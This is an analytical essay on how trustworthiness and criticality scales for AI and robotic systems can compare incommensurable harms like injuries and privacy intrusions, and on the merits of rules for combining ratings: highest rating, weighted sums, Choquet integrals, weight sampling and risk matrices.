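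The difference matters to anyone writing a standard. If the ranking is vague, a committee can settle it by drawing a line, much as the law makes people adults at 18. Opponents reply that the law settles whether to *call* somebody an adult, but if a committee ruled that the leak is worse, the patients would still ask whether it really is. That reply seems right about the moral question, but it matters less for a criticality scale, because the committee needs a workable line and doesn't have to claim that it discovered one.

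### In what respect?

Chang argues that one thing can be better or worse than another only in some respect, which the 1997 *Introduction* calls a *covering value*. Similarly, one stick can be longer or heavier than another, but not simply greater. Apples and oranges can be compared by how well they prevent scurvy, and oranges are better. If the covering value doesn't apply to the things being compared, the comparison makes no sense, as when somebody asks whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue.

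A criticality scale could have at least three covering values. Suppose a faulty battery in the ward robot could kill a patient, but a well-tested switch almost always cuts the power in time. The robot also stores its footage unencrypted, where any visitor could copy it.

| Covering value | What the panel asks | Which problem ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the harm | How much would it damage somebody's life? | The battery, since the patient could die |
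| Urgency of protection | How much do the safeguards need to improve? | The footage, since it has no protection |
| Rigour owed | How carefully must developers build and check the safeguard? | Possibly neither, if the switch and the encryption both deserve independent tests |

Most severity tables are meant to measure the *badness of the harm*. This measure suits injuries well, but it is hard to apply to wrongs that leave nobody worse off, such as copying a patient's data without the patient ever finding out.

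*Urgency* explains why a car's ASIL depends on exposure and controllability as well as severity, but urgency changes with every safeguard. Once the developers encrypt the footage, improving its protection is no longer urgent, although the encryption must still work. A level that determines how carefully to build the encryption cannot drop just because the encryption exists.

*Rigour owed* fits the purpose of criticality levels best, and it may avoid the need to compare harms. Elizabeth Anderson gives the example of somebody who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks most people would ask what they owe each person rather than compare how much the two are worth. A manufacturer could likewise owe patients an independent test of the switch and an independent test of the encryption without judging death and exposure equally bad. If there is money for only one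 test, however, somebody has to decide which duty is stronger, and the answer probably depends partly on how bad each harm would be.

A panel has to keep to the same covering value throughout, whichever one it chooses. Chang imagines the judge of a piano competition who cannot rank two finalists by musical talent and gives the prize to the one with the more delightful phrasing. The loser is entitled to complain because the judge has switched criteria. A panel makes the same switch when it grades falls by the injury and data leaks by the likely fine, and readers cannot tell this from the finished table of grades.

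"Trustworthiness" itself might be the covering value. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang allows a covering value to be just a list of everything relevant, such as salary, interest and free time for a career. On that view, a project's chosen list of properties is enough for a comparison to make sense. But two manufacturers who chose different lists under VDE-AR-E 2842-61 would be comparing harms in different respects.

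By 2013 Chang requires more than a list of items, because a list does not determine how much each item matters, and that can change with the situation. Suppose an emergency doctor works 16 hours a day when 20 would save more patients, and spends some of the remaining time on good dinners. Most people would rank a human life above a good meal, but the doctor has not made a mistake about the value of life, because the decision is about living a balanced life, and meals are part of one. By the same reasoning, privacy could matter more in a changing room than in intensive care, so no fixed ranking of safety and privacy would suit both rooms.

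### Easy cases at the ends

Nobody hesitates to rank a death as worse than a receptionist's brief glimpse of a patient's appointment, or the publication of psychiatric records as worse than a bruise. So privacy and physical safety cannot be incomparable merely because they are different kinds of value. Chang uses comparisons like these against arguments that rest only on the diversity of values. If the difference between music and sculpture made Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable, it would also make Mozart incomparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary bad artist, yet Mozart is clearly better.

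This explains why a coarse scale can look convincing. A committee that tests its scale on the glimpse, the bruise, the published records and the death will find that everyone agrees. People disagree about the harms in between, such as the 12-week fracture and the leaked footage.

Suppose grade 3 starts at injuries that take 12 weeks to heal, and injuries that heal sooner get a 2. The panel could not rank the leak against either the 11-week or the 12-week fracture, but it still has to give the leak a grade. A 2 ranks the leak below the 12-week fracture and a 3 ranks it above the 11-week one, so either grade commits the panel to a ranking it has rejected.

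If both fractures were well inside grade 2, the leak could share their grade without this problem. As in the US military's severity categories, sharing a grade would then mean only that the harms call for a similar response. The problem arises only at the boundaries between grades. A three-grade scale has two boundaries and a five-grade scale has four, so fewer grades mean fewer arbitrary rankings. But fewer grades also group very different harms together, and the remaining boundaries matter more because each one separates very different sets of requirements.

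How serious this problem is depends on which cases need rating. A hospital that dealt only with brief glimpses and deaths could use almost any scale, because the two differ so much in severity. The fall detectors mostly involve broken hips, hours on the floor and intimate footage, which belong in the middle of the scale.

### Rights as limits

Grading a privacy violation assumes that it comes in amounts that other harms can match or exceed. Robert Nozick rejected this view of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit how people may pursue their goals, rather than as goals to maximise.

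Suppose a hospital suspects an employee of selling footage of patients. Secretly filming the staff changing room might identify the culprit and prevent dozens of further intrusions. If the hospital only wanted to minimise the total loss of privacy, it would have a good reason to do this. On Nozick's view, the filming would still be wrong, because the staff have a right not to be filmed there, and protecting other people's rights does not cancel it. Ronald Dworkin similarly describes rights as trumps, which defeat ordinary appeals to the general good. On his view, the hospital could not justify the filming on the grounds that it saves money on night staff.

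If this is correct, even the top grade would misrepresent a violation of privacy. A 4 for filming can be outweighed by a 4 for falls plus some further consideration, whereas a constraint would rule out the filming before the panel started grading.

The objection does not by itself put privacy above safety, since patients also have a right not to be injured. But constraints usually apply more strictly to what people do than to what they fail to prevent. Filming patients is something the hospital does, whereas missing a fall is a failure to prevent harm. A severity grade records only how bad the outcome is, so it leaves out this difference. The difference is arguably smaller for a hospital than for a passer-by, because a hospital has taken on a duty to look after its patients.

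Critics of absolute constraints ask what happens when the stakes are enormous. One reply is *threshold deontology*, the view that some acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm, but only up to a point. In Chang's example, preventing a nuclear holocaust could justify breaking a duty when ordinary benefits could not. This view requires comparing values again, at least at the threshold, and the threshold is hard to place. If saving 100 lives justifies the secret filming, it is hard to explain why saving 99 does not. A defender can answer that the threshold is vague, as it is for baldness, but that there are still clear cases on both sides.

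Risk creates another difficulty for absolute constraints. Any hospital that keeps records risks leaking them, so no hospital could keep records if patients' rights ruled out every such risk. If those rights rule out only large risks, somebody has to decide what counts as large, and the constraint again depends on amounts. The constraint view, like Almada and Petit's criticism of the AI Act, is therefore most convincing for deliberate intrusions and least convincing for accidental leaks.

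A priority rule can also protect rights, and it needs no common unit. The hospital could compare two alarms on privacy first and consider missed falls only if the alarms tie. James Griffin distinguished two forms of priority. In *trumping*, any amount of one value outranks any amount of the other. In *discontinuity*, only a large enough amount of the first value outranks any amount of the second. Chang illustrates discontinuity with the use of a big toe, which might outrank any quantity of chocolate, while something less might not. Discontinuity would also explain the common judgment about the pointless consent form, since a death can outrank any number of five-minute delays.

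If privacy has strict priority over safety, safety counts only when the alarms tie on privacy. When the hospital measures privacy finely, with 3.1 expected leaks per decade for one alarm and 3.2 for the other, the alarms almost never tie, so missed falls almost never affect the choice. With three or four coarse grades, ties are common and safety regularly decides the matter. Coarse grades are therefore an advantage here, although the choice of grades then determines how often safety matters.

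Incommensurability does not settle this dispute. Mather (2002), in *Law-Making and Incommensurability*, discusses arguments from it both for and against absolute rights.

### Does ethics belong on the list?

Putzer and Wozniak list ethical compliance next to safety, security and privacy. Whether it belongs there depends on what "ethics" means.

One reason for a separate entry is that the other properties miss some wrongs. Suppose the ward robot calms confused patients at night by telling them that their daughter is on her way. This is deceitful, even though nobody gets hurt, no data leaks, the robot treats all patients alike, and the lie may well be legal. In a large project, each property on the list has somebody responsible for it and time set aside to check it, so a wrong that belongs to no property will probably get neither. Overlap with the other properties is a weak objection, because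 they already overlap with each other.

The case against a separate entry for ethics starts from the reason an injury gets a high grade, which is presumably that it is wrong to expose people to injury without good cause. The same goes for exposing their secrets or treating them unfairly. Ethics is then the standpoint from which people weigh safety against privacy. In Chang's terms, ethics is the covering value, while safety and privacy are *contributory values* that make up its content. Chang's example is philosophical talent, which consists of qualities such as originality, clarity and insight. An appointments committee that gave marks for each of these qualities and again for philosophical talent would count them twice.

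The double counting can change a result. If the review panel summed its grades for the two fall detectors, even though the grades are ordinal, the cameras would score 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and the floor sensors 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so the cameras would look less risky. If the panel then included an ethics grade, giving the cameras a 4 because filming people as they undress is wrong and the sensors a 2, the totals would be 10 and 9. The order would reverse although the panel had learned nothing new. If the panel used the highest grade instead of the sum, the cameras would score 4 and the sensors 3, with or without the ethics grade.

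If ethics has a separate entry, a panel could also conclude that a system is unethical but acceptable overall because it is safe and reliable. This conclusion is contradictory if "acceptable" means morally acceptable.

Defenders of the separate entry can answer that not every consideration is moral. Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century philosopher, thought that duty and self-interest rest on different basic principles and can conflict. A company that grades a project by everything it has at stake, including its own money, is weighing ethics against something else. The dispute therefore depends partly on the covering value. Ethics is the standpoint for the whole scale if the scale concerns what developers owe to other people, but it is one consideration among several if the scale concerns what is at stake for the project. In the second case, the company should not present the result as a moral verdict.

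For a scale about harm to people, the most sensible solution is to keep the ethics entry but limit it to wrongs that no other entry covers, such as deception, manipulation and humiliation. Someone would then still look for the robot's lie, and the filming would be counted only once. The entry also needs a more precise name than "ethics". Compliance with a published code of ethics could be a separate property, like compliance with the law, since a developer can break a code without doing anything wrong.

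### What follows for three to five grades

When a committee has to place the leaked footage on a scale that already includes the fractures, the kind of judgment it makes depends on how the harms are related.

| If the leak and the fractures are ... | Is there a correct grade for the leak? | What the committee does |
|---|---|---|
| Always rankable, though people may not know how | Yes | Makes an estimate, which more evidence could improve |
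| Borderline cases (Broome) | Several grades are acceptable | Draws a line |
| On a par (Chang) | No grade expresses the relation | Makes a choice and commits to it |
| Incomparable (Raz) | No | Chooses without a ranking to rely on |
| Subject to a right that acts as a limit (Nozick) | The question does not arise for deliberate intrusions | Excludes them before any grading |

A shared grade can mean that harms deserve the same measures, but it cannot mean that they are on a par. The leak can be on a par with both the 11-week fracture and the 12-week fracture, although one fracture is worse than the other. If the leak shared a grade with each of them, the two fractures would also share a grade, which would wrongly imply that they are on a par. Recording the leak as "2 to 3" does not solve this. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* proves mathematically that ranges of value cannot represent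 parity.

If harms are incomparable, assigning each one a single number cannot give its position in the order, as Rabinowicz explains in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*. Rabinowicz notes that lists of several numbers might still represent how the harms are related, which is a point in favour of profiles.

A ranking by decree can still be useful, because a series of defensible decisions can lead to a worse result. Suppose the hospital replaces its camera alarm with floor sensors, on the grounds that neither is better. Two years later it replaces the sensors with another camera alarm on the same grounds, but the new cameras are slightly worse than the original ones in every respect. A fixed ranking of the three systems would have blocked one of the two replacements. A coarse scale that gave all three the same grade would not have, so the hospital would also need to compare systems within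 a grade.

This leaves the question of who should decide. Reiff argues in *Incommensurability and moral value* that people are free to believe in incommensurability or not, depending on which conception of morality they adopt. A standards committee that puts injuries and intrusions on one scale would then be adopting a moral position for everyone who uses the standard. Health services face a similar problem when they prioritise treatments. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* discusses two remedies: a decision process that supplies reasons of its own, and an extra criterion that produces a conventional ranking. Under the first, the hospital's patients and nurses could help decide where the leak belongs. Under the second, the less reversible harm could get the higher grade, which would put the leaked footage above both fractures.

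## Rules for turning several ratings into one level

Even after a committee has placed injuries and privacy intrusions on one scale, a system still has several ratings, and somebody has to combine them into a single criticality level. Many schemes for assessing AI leave this step to the assessor. Those that prescribe a formula usually take the highest rating, average the ratings, or add some scores and subtract others. They tend to apply the same formula to every system, whether it recommends films or doses of medicine. Schemes that ask assessors to consider the context rarely explain how it should change the calculation.

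Which product a hospital buys can depend on the rule it uses. The review panel's grades for safety, privacy and unequal treatment were 1, 4 and 1 for the camera alarm (design A) and 3, 2 and 2 for the floor sensors (design B). As before, the cameras look less risky if the grades are added (6 against 7), but the sensors look less risky if only the highest grade counts (3 against 4).

### The highest rating

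The best-known example of using the highest rating as the overall level comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), a federal agency rates the possible impact of three kinds of security failure as low, moderate or high. These are a loss of confidentiality (someone reads information without permission), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) and availability (someone makes it unavailable).

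Most systems hold several types of information. For each kind of failure, the agency takes the highest rating among them, the "high-water mark". This still leaves a profile with three entries. Two years later, in FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) applied the high-water mark a second time, across the three entries:

level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability).

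The table applies this formula to two example systems from FIPS 199.

| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing system with contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Control system of a power plant | Moderate | High | High | High |

In the second example, the plant's managers first rated confidentiality as low, then raised it to moderate because a breach could expose how the system works. The overall level is high with either rating.

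NIST justifies the rule by arguing that, in most cases, a failure of one kind eventually leads to the others. For example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password can read files, alter them and lock everybody else out. A high rating for one kind of failure is therefore a reason to worry about all three.

That justification applies to only part of what a trustworthiness level is meant to cover. A break-in could affect both the ward robot's privacy and its safety, but filming patients as they undress does not make the camera alarm miss falls, and a floor sensor that detects lightweight patients poorly does not expose anybody's data. When harms arise independently, a privacy rating of 4 is not evidence of a safety problem.

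The level also determines which security controls an agency has to start from. For a high-impact system, it is the strictest of three sets, which cover 17 areas from staff training to the disposal of old disks. The agency may tailor the set, but by default a system that is high-impact only because it must never go down also gets the strict set's controls that are unrelated to keeping it running.

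NIST keeps privacy controls partly outside this arrangement. Confidentiality includes the protection of personal information, so the potential harm from a leak can raise a system's level. But NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) has a separate set of privacy controls that applies "irrespective of impact level". An agency can therefore start from the same privacy controls whether it processes personal data in a low-impact or a high-impact system.

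Taking the highest rating also becomes less informative as a scheme covers more properties. Three properties, each rated low, moderate or high, have 27 possible profiles. One gives a low level, 7 give a moderate level and 19 (70%) give a high level. With the 11 properties that a trustworthiness project might choose, almost 99% of the possible profiles give a high level. Real systems aren't spread evenly across the possible profiles, but adding a property can only raise the level or leave it unchanged. Under a rule such as VDE-AR-E 2842-61, which lets each project choose its own properties, a manufacturer that wanted a low level would have a reason to keep the list short.

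### The weakest property as a ceiling

A closely related rule applies to scales on which a higher level is better. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) proposed six levels for robots. The levels grade the strength of a justified claim of trustworthiness, so they describe what developers have shown rather than how much is at stake.

| Level | What the developers can justify |
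|---|---|
| T0 | No claim, even if demonstrations look impressive |
| T1 | Narrow, predefined behaviour within physical limits and under constant supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with a person ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task under tested conditions, including recognising when to stop or ask for help |
| T4 | Several tasks, including handling foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
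| T5 | A claim that stays justified while tasks, software and surroundings change |

Assessors consider five things: capability, safety and residual risk, the dependability of the whole system, the evidence, and governance during use. The overall level cannot exceed the least well-supported "safety-critical dimension":

level ≤ min(support for each safety-critical dimension).

Suppose assessors could grade the ward robot separately on all five, and gave it 4 for capability, 3 for safety, 4 for dependability, 2 for evidence and 3 for governance. If all five are safety-critical, the evidence rating limits the robot to T2, although its average is 3.2. Better sensors would not raise that limit, but more tests might if they strengthened the evidence.

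This rule is reasonable when the ratings cover parts of one argument. Excellent sensors are no reason to trust a robot at night if nobody has tested it in the dark. Yang and colleagues likewise reject the idea that high capability can make up for uncontrolled physical risk. But they don't specify which of the five dimensions are safety-critical, and they leave numerical thresholds to future field-specific standards. They describe the levels as an analytical tool, not a certification scheme.

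The paper's five dimensions do not include privacy or fairness, although it lists privacy violations among the possible consequences of untrustworthy robots. If these dimensions were added, a ward robot with thorough evidence about falls but none about how it handles footage would drop to T0. That would be a fair warning to patients, but it would give a hospital no credit for the safety evidence, because the robot would have the same level as one that nobody had tested.

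### The weighted sum

Adding ratings is the obvious alternative, and both Canada's questionnaire and HEAVENS do it. In general, each rating r has a weight w that expresses how much its property matters:

total = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + w₃ × r₃.

With equal weights, the cameras win, 6 to 7. If safety and unequal treatment each keep a weight of 1, the sensors win when privacy's weight is above 1.5. People who care a lot about privacy can thus get a different result and state exactly how much they care.

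But the grades are ordinal, so another panel could use 1, 2, 3 and 10 instead of 1 to 4 without changing their order. The table shows what happens to the fall detectors under this change, and under a second one in which the panel halves every privacy grade.

| Grades | Sum for A | Sum for B | Lower sum | Highest for A | Highest for B | Lower maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 7 | A | 4 | 3 | B |
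| 4 relabelled as 10 | 12 | 7 | B | 10 | 3 | B |
| Privacy grades halved | 4 | 6 | A | 2 | 3 | A |

Relabelling the top grade reverses the order of the sums, even though the alarms and the order of the grades haven't changed. The original result therefore depended on treating the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. Adding ratings makes sense only if the distances between grades are meaningful. If the hospital copied the steep steps of HEAVENS and gave its four grades 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points, the cameras would have 1,002 and the sensors 120. As the steps get steeper, the sum depends more on the highest rating.

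The highest-rating rule gives the same result after the first change because the panel relabelled the grade for all properties at once. The result doesn't hold after the second change, because halving the privacy grades keeps their order but gives a severe intrusion the same number as a mild injury. The rule therefore doesn't depend on the distances between grades, but it does require each grade to mean the same severity for every property. The panel's preference for sensors under this rule is sound only if someone has correctly judged that filming patients, rated 4, is worse than missing their falls, rated 3.

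### Properties that overlap

A weighted sum also counts each property separately, even if two of them largely reflect the same thing. Design A gets good grades for both safety and equal treatment because it detects falls well, so a sum arguably rewards one strength twice. Conversely, the previous section's separate grade for "ethics" penalised the same filming twice.

The French research programme Confiance.ai has looked for a rule that can handle such overlaps. Its method, which Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, describe, has four steps:

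1. Arrange the relevant properties in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root and specific qualities at the ends of the branches.
2. Choose a measure for each quality.
3. Convert all the measures to a common scale from 0 (the quality is completely absent) to 1 (completely satisfied).
4. Combine the results.

Mattioli and colleagues compare the task to combining oranges and apples, and this problem arises in their third step. The endpoints of the common scale act as hidden weights. A small leak uses up the whole privacy scale if a score of 0 stands for one visitor glimpsing the footage, but barely lowers the score if 0 stands for publication on the internet. They recommend setting the scores with MACBETH, a procedure in which people judge how large the differences between options are. This can supply the distances needed to add the scores, but people still have to make the comparisons.

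For the last step, they propose the *Choquet integral*, which extends the weighted sum by giving a weight to every group of properties as well as to each single one. The weight of a group, written μ, is the score that a system would deserve if it were perfect on those properties and had 0 on all others. The group of all properties has a weight of 1, the empty group has 0, and adding a property to a group can never lower its weight. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, give the general formula. For three properties, with the scores sorted from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, x₃, it becomes

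score = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) × μ(the two best properties) + (x₃ − x₂) × μ(the best property).

To apply this to the fall detectors, suppose the panel converts its grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into scores of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so that higher is better. This again assumes that the grades are equally spaced.

| | Safety | Privacy | Equal treatment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A (video cameras) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
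| Design B (floor pressure sensors) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.56 |

In an equally weighted average, every pair of properties has a weight of 2/3. Now suppose the panel decides that safety and equal treatment overlap, so that being perfect on those two deserves only 0.5, whereas privacy and equal treatment together deserve 0.7. Each single property keeps a weight of 1/3. For design A, the lowest score is 0 and the two best are 1, so

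A = 0 + (1 − 0) × 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

For design B, the lowest score is 1/3 and the two best are 2/3, so

B = 1/3 + (2/3 − 1/3) × 0.7 + 0 = 0.57.

This result favours the sensors, whereas the average favoured the cameras. The Choquet integral includes several simpler rules as special cases. If the weight of every group is the sum of its members' weights, the result is an ordinary weighted sum. If every group except the complete one has a weight of 0, only the lowest score counts, as with the robots' ceiling.

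This flexibility requires the panel to set many weights, 6 for 3 properties and 2,046 for 11. Campello and colleagues reduce the number by considering only interactions between pairs, which for 11 properties leaves the importance of each property and 55 pairwise interactions. They also derive the interactions from data. In their ranking of 62 countries by AI capacity, they treat two indicators that usually rise together as partly redundant.

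Correlations are a poor substitute for judgment when setting the weights for trustworthiness ratings. If the alarms on the market that miss few falls also happened to leak little footage, safety and privacy would appear to overlap in the data. But a patient harmed by a leak would have lost something quite different from a patient left on the floor. The weights are supposed to express what matters to people, which can't be inferred from a correlation between product ratings.

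In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues called Confiance.ai's step for combining ratings "work in progress". Looking for something better than a sum, Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) later based the step on tropical algebra in *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*. This form of arithmetic replaces addition with taking the larger (or the smaller) of two numbers, so the method is related to using the highest rating.

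### Trying many weights

Both sums and Choquet integrals need weights, which people find hard to choose. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, therefore draws thousands of random sets of weights and calculates each candidate's weighted sum for every set. A candidate's score is the share of sets in which it comes first. Users who care more about one property can make the draws favour it, and can choose how strongly.

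For the fall detectors, the shares can be calculated geometrically, without random draws. If every division of importance among the three properties is equally likely, the cameras have the lower risk for two thirds of the possible weights and the sensors for one third. This is more informative than "6 against 7" because the hospital learns that a substantial minority of reasonable people would choose the sensors.

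But the method, like the sum, works only if the distances between grades are meaningful. If the panel relabels its grade 4 as 10, the cameras' share falls from 67% to 29%. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, even though the method tries every possible weight.

#### Results against averaging and Pareto selection

Steinle tested the method on two published evaluations of language models that are now very old. TrustLLM covers 21 models and six properties, and DecodingTrust covers eight models and eight properties. One baseline was *Pareto selection*, which needs no weights and removes a model only if another is at least as good on every property and better on at least one.

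| | TrustLLM | DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Models left after Pareto selection | 11 of 21 | 7 of 8 |
| Winner by simple averaging | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
| Winner by sampling, no property favoured | GPT-4 (45% of samples) | Llama 2 (56%) |
| Winner by sampling, robustness favoured | GPT-4 (94%) | GPT-4 (81%) |
| Winner by sampling, privacy favoured | Llama 2 (88%) | Llama 2 (92%) |

Sampling weights has a practical advantage over Pareto selection because it always produced a winner. Pareto selection never narrowed the candidates to fewer than half, and it removed none of the 21 models when TrustLLM's many sub-properties also counted separately. But a model that wins for only 45% of the sampled weights is a weak winner, since other models were best for most of the weights.

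Sampling's advantage over averaging is smaller than it looks. With no property favoured, both methods chose the same models. A weighted average takes account of what users care about, so Steinle's objection that averages ignore this applies only to unweighted ones. Sampling adds a measure of how much the result depends on the weights.

Sampling also discards information, because only first places count. In TrustLLM, Baidu's model ERNIE came second by averaging, with 75.1% to GPT-4's 80.6%, yet its sampled score was 0.0%. A hospital that could not get its first choice would want to know about a good second choice. Campello and colleagues use a similar method to rank countries, but they avoid this loss by recording how often each country takes each place.

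#### The compromise that never wins

About half of the models that survived Pareto selection never came first, even after 100 million samples. Steinle concludes that such models should not count as trustworthy, because hardly any preferences would favour them. The conclusion does not follow, and a small example explains why. Suppose three alarms have these risk grades:

| | Safety | Privacy | Sum | Highest grade |
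|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm X | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Alarm Y | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Alarm Z | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

No alarm beats Z on both properties, but Z can never win by a weighted sum. Its weighted average is always 3, and for any weights at least one other alarm averages 2.5 or less. More samples would not change this. The highest-rating rule chooses Z because it is the only alarm without a severe risk. A hospital may sensibly want to avoid severe failures of any kind, but no set of weights expresses that preference on these grades. A weighted sum therefore excludes some compromises before anyone has chosen a weight.

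### What order alone cannot support

The trouble with relabelled grades is an instance of a general result. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections in which voters rank candidates. It holds equally if properties take the place of voters and designs take the place of candidates. Suppose a hospital has at least three designs and at least two properties, and wants a rule that meets five conditions:

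- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a complete overall ranking, which may contain ties but no cycles.
- If one design is better than another on every property, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two designs depends only on how the properties rank those two, not on any third design.
- No single property settles every comparison in which it favours one design over another.

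No rule meets all five conditions. Replacing rankings with numerical grades does not help if the grades only express an order within each property and can't be compared across properties. Anyone could then renumber the privacy grades, keeping their order, without changing the safety grades. A rule that must give the same result after any such change can use only the rankings. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that meaningful distances between grades within each property don't help either if grades still can't be compared across properties.

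Suppose there are only two properties, and one design is safer while another is more private. A rule that meets the conditions must settle every such conflict the same way, because it has no information about how large the differences are. If it always favors the safer design, or always the more private one, that one property decides the result. If it always declares a tie, the small-improvement argument applies to the rule as it did to values. Imagine a third design that is slightly safer and slightly more private than the first but still less private than the second. It ties with the second, as the first does, so it must also tie with the first, although it is better on both properties.

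The first condition makes sense for a standard, which has to work for products that nobody has designed yet, so its writers cannot know which combinations of rankings will occur. The condition is arguably too demanding for a hospital with three particular alarms. Voters may rank candidates however they like, but the facts determine which alarm films more, so the hospital needs a rule only for the rankings of those three.

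There are several ways out, each with a price.

| Way out | Rule it allows | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Match the grades across properties | Highest rating | A committee must decide which intrusion equals which injury |
| Also make the distances comparable | Weighted sum | The committee must set exchange rates too |
| Let one property decide | Privacy first, safety only for ties | Safety hardly matters if the privacy grades are fine |
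| Let third designs affect the order | Points for places in each ranking | A poor product can change the result |
| Allow cycles | The majority of properties decides | There may be no best design |
| Allow gaps in the ranking | Pareto selection | Most designs may remain in the running |

*Points for places* can easily go wrong, because adding products that no one should buy can reverse the order of the others. With only the two fall detectors, the cameras come first on two of three properties and win. If two more designs come onto the market, both could be worse than the sensors on all three properties but better than the cameras on privacy. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last, the cameras would then have 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 points and the sensors would win with 2 + 3 + 2 = 7.

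Sampling has the same weakness. Steinle suspects that GPT-3.5 took first places from GPT-4 in DecodingTrust. If a second camera alarm won half of the weightings that now favour design A, each of the three alarms would win a third of the weightings, even though the hospital had learned nothing new about A or B.

*Majority decisions* can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Suppose three designs rank, from best to worst, P, Q, R on safety, Q, R, P on privacy, and R, P, Q on equal treatment. Then P beats Q on two properties, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. A purchasing committee that compared two designs and then compared the winner with the third would choose whichever design it considered last.

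If every measurement has a true zero, as missed falls per year and hours of identifiable footage do, the hospital can multiply the amounts instead of adding them. Counting the footage in minutes would multiply every design's result by 60 and leave their order unchanged, so the hospital doesn't need an exchange rate between falls and footage. But the floor sensors record no footage, so their product is zero, the best possible score, however many falls they miss.

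A committee can grade each system by itself, without ranking designs, by rating it "high" if it exceeds a set threshold for any property. This rule avoids the theorem's impossibility, but only by matching the properties at one point. If the committee sets the privacy threshold at published footage and the safety threshold at a broken hip, either harm leads to the same rating, which is the first way out listed in the table.

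### Errors that enter before the combination

Assessors often rate a single property by combining likelihood and severity in a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the case where likelihood and severity are quantities and risk is their product. Even then, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, which may be less than 10%. Many pairs get the same rating even though one risk is much larger.

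Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Cox's example has two classes each for likelihood and severity, divided at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hazard rates low if both values are below 0.5, and medium if only one is. Suppose severe hazards are rare and frequent ones are mild, so that the two values always add up to 0.75.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Actual risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
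| First hazard | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| Second hazard | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

In this example, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one, so a manager who followed the matrix would do worse than one who tossed a coin. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

Rare but fatal falls and constant filming fit this pattern, so the matrix is least reliable for the kind of comparison required by a scale that covers several properties.

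Cox also set out three modest conditions for a matrix to avoid the worst errors: every risk in the top class should be larger than every risk in the bottom class, a slight increase in risk should not move the rating straight from bottom to top, and equal risks should have equal ratings as far as the grid allows. For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three ratings, only one pattern of ratings meets all three conditions. One corner cell gets the top rating, the five cells with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity get the bottom rating, and the other three get the middle one. A catastrophic hazard in the lowest likelihood class would therefore get the lowest rating, because that class includes hazards that almost never happen. Many safety engineers would reject that result, but to avoid it they have to give up one of the conditions or use real estimates of likelihood.

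No combination rule can correct such errors. If a matrix rates the privacy risk one grade too high, the highest-rating rule may make the combined level one grade too high as well, and a weighted sum multiplies the error by the weight for privacy. Cox wanted people to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgments behind them, but did not recommend abandoning matrices altogether.

### What each rule leaves out

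Different combinations of ratings can lead to the same level, and the rules differ in which distinctions they lose.

| Rule | What the ratings must support | What readers cannot recover from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | Grades that match across properties | Every rating below the highest, and how many properties share it |
| Weakest property as a ceiling | Matching levels of support | Any strength beyond the weakest point |
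| Weighted sum | Comparable distances and one set of weights | Whether one severe risk or several moderate ones produced the total |
| Choquet integral | Comparable distances and a weight for each group | The same, and which of the many weights mattered |
| Sampling over weights | Comparable distances, but no fixed weights | How narrowly a candidate lost |

Adding the ratings lets good ones make up for bad ones. A system graded 4 for privacy, 1 for safety and 1 for ethics gets the same total as a system graded 2 on all three, although only the first has a severe risk. Such compensation is sensible if the same people get both the benefit and the harm, as when patients accept some filming in return for faster help. It is harder to defend if very small patients lie on the floor for longer so that everyone else has more privacy.

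Using the highest rating as the level prevents this but ignores the other ratings. Ratings of 4, 1 and 1 give the same level as three 4s. If the camera alarm missed so many falls that its safety rating rose from 1 to 4, its level would not change, because another of its ratings is already 4.

These gaps also affect what manufacturers do. If the ratings are added, a manufacturer can lower the total by improving whichever property costs least to improve, even if it was already good. The camera maker could not lower its safety grade further, but the sensor maker could improve the detection of light patients without reducing missed falls. If the highest rating sets the level, only improving the worst property can lower it. The sensor maker would then have to reduce missed falls. The camera maker could save money on fall detection until its safety grade also reached 4, without raising its level.

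A standard can combine the two approaches by setting a maximum grade for each property and adding the grades only for systems within every limit. With a limit of 3 for every property, the cameras would fail on privacy, and the committee would choose the sensors even though their sum is higher. With a limit of 4 for privacy, it would choose the cameras again. The committee has to defend a limit for each property, but it can explain a limit to patients more easily than a weight of 1.5. If no affordable alarm meets every limit, the committee has to decide which limit to relax.

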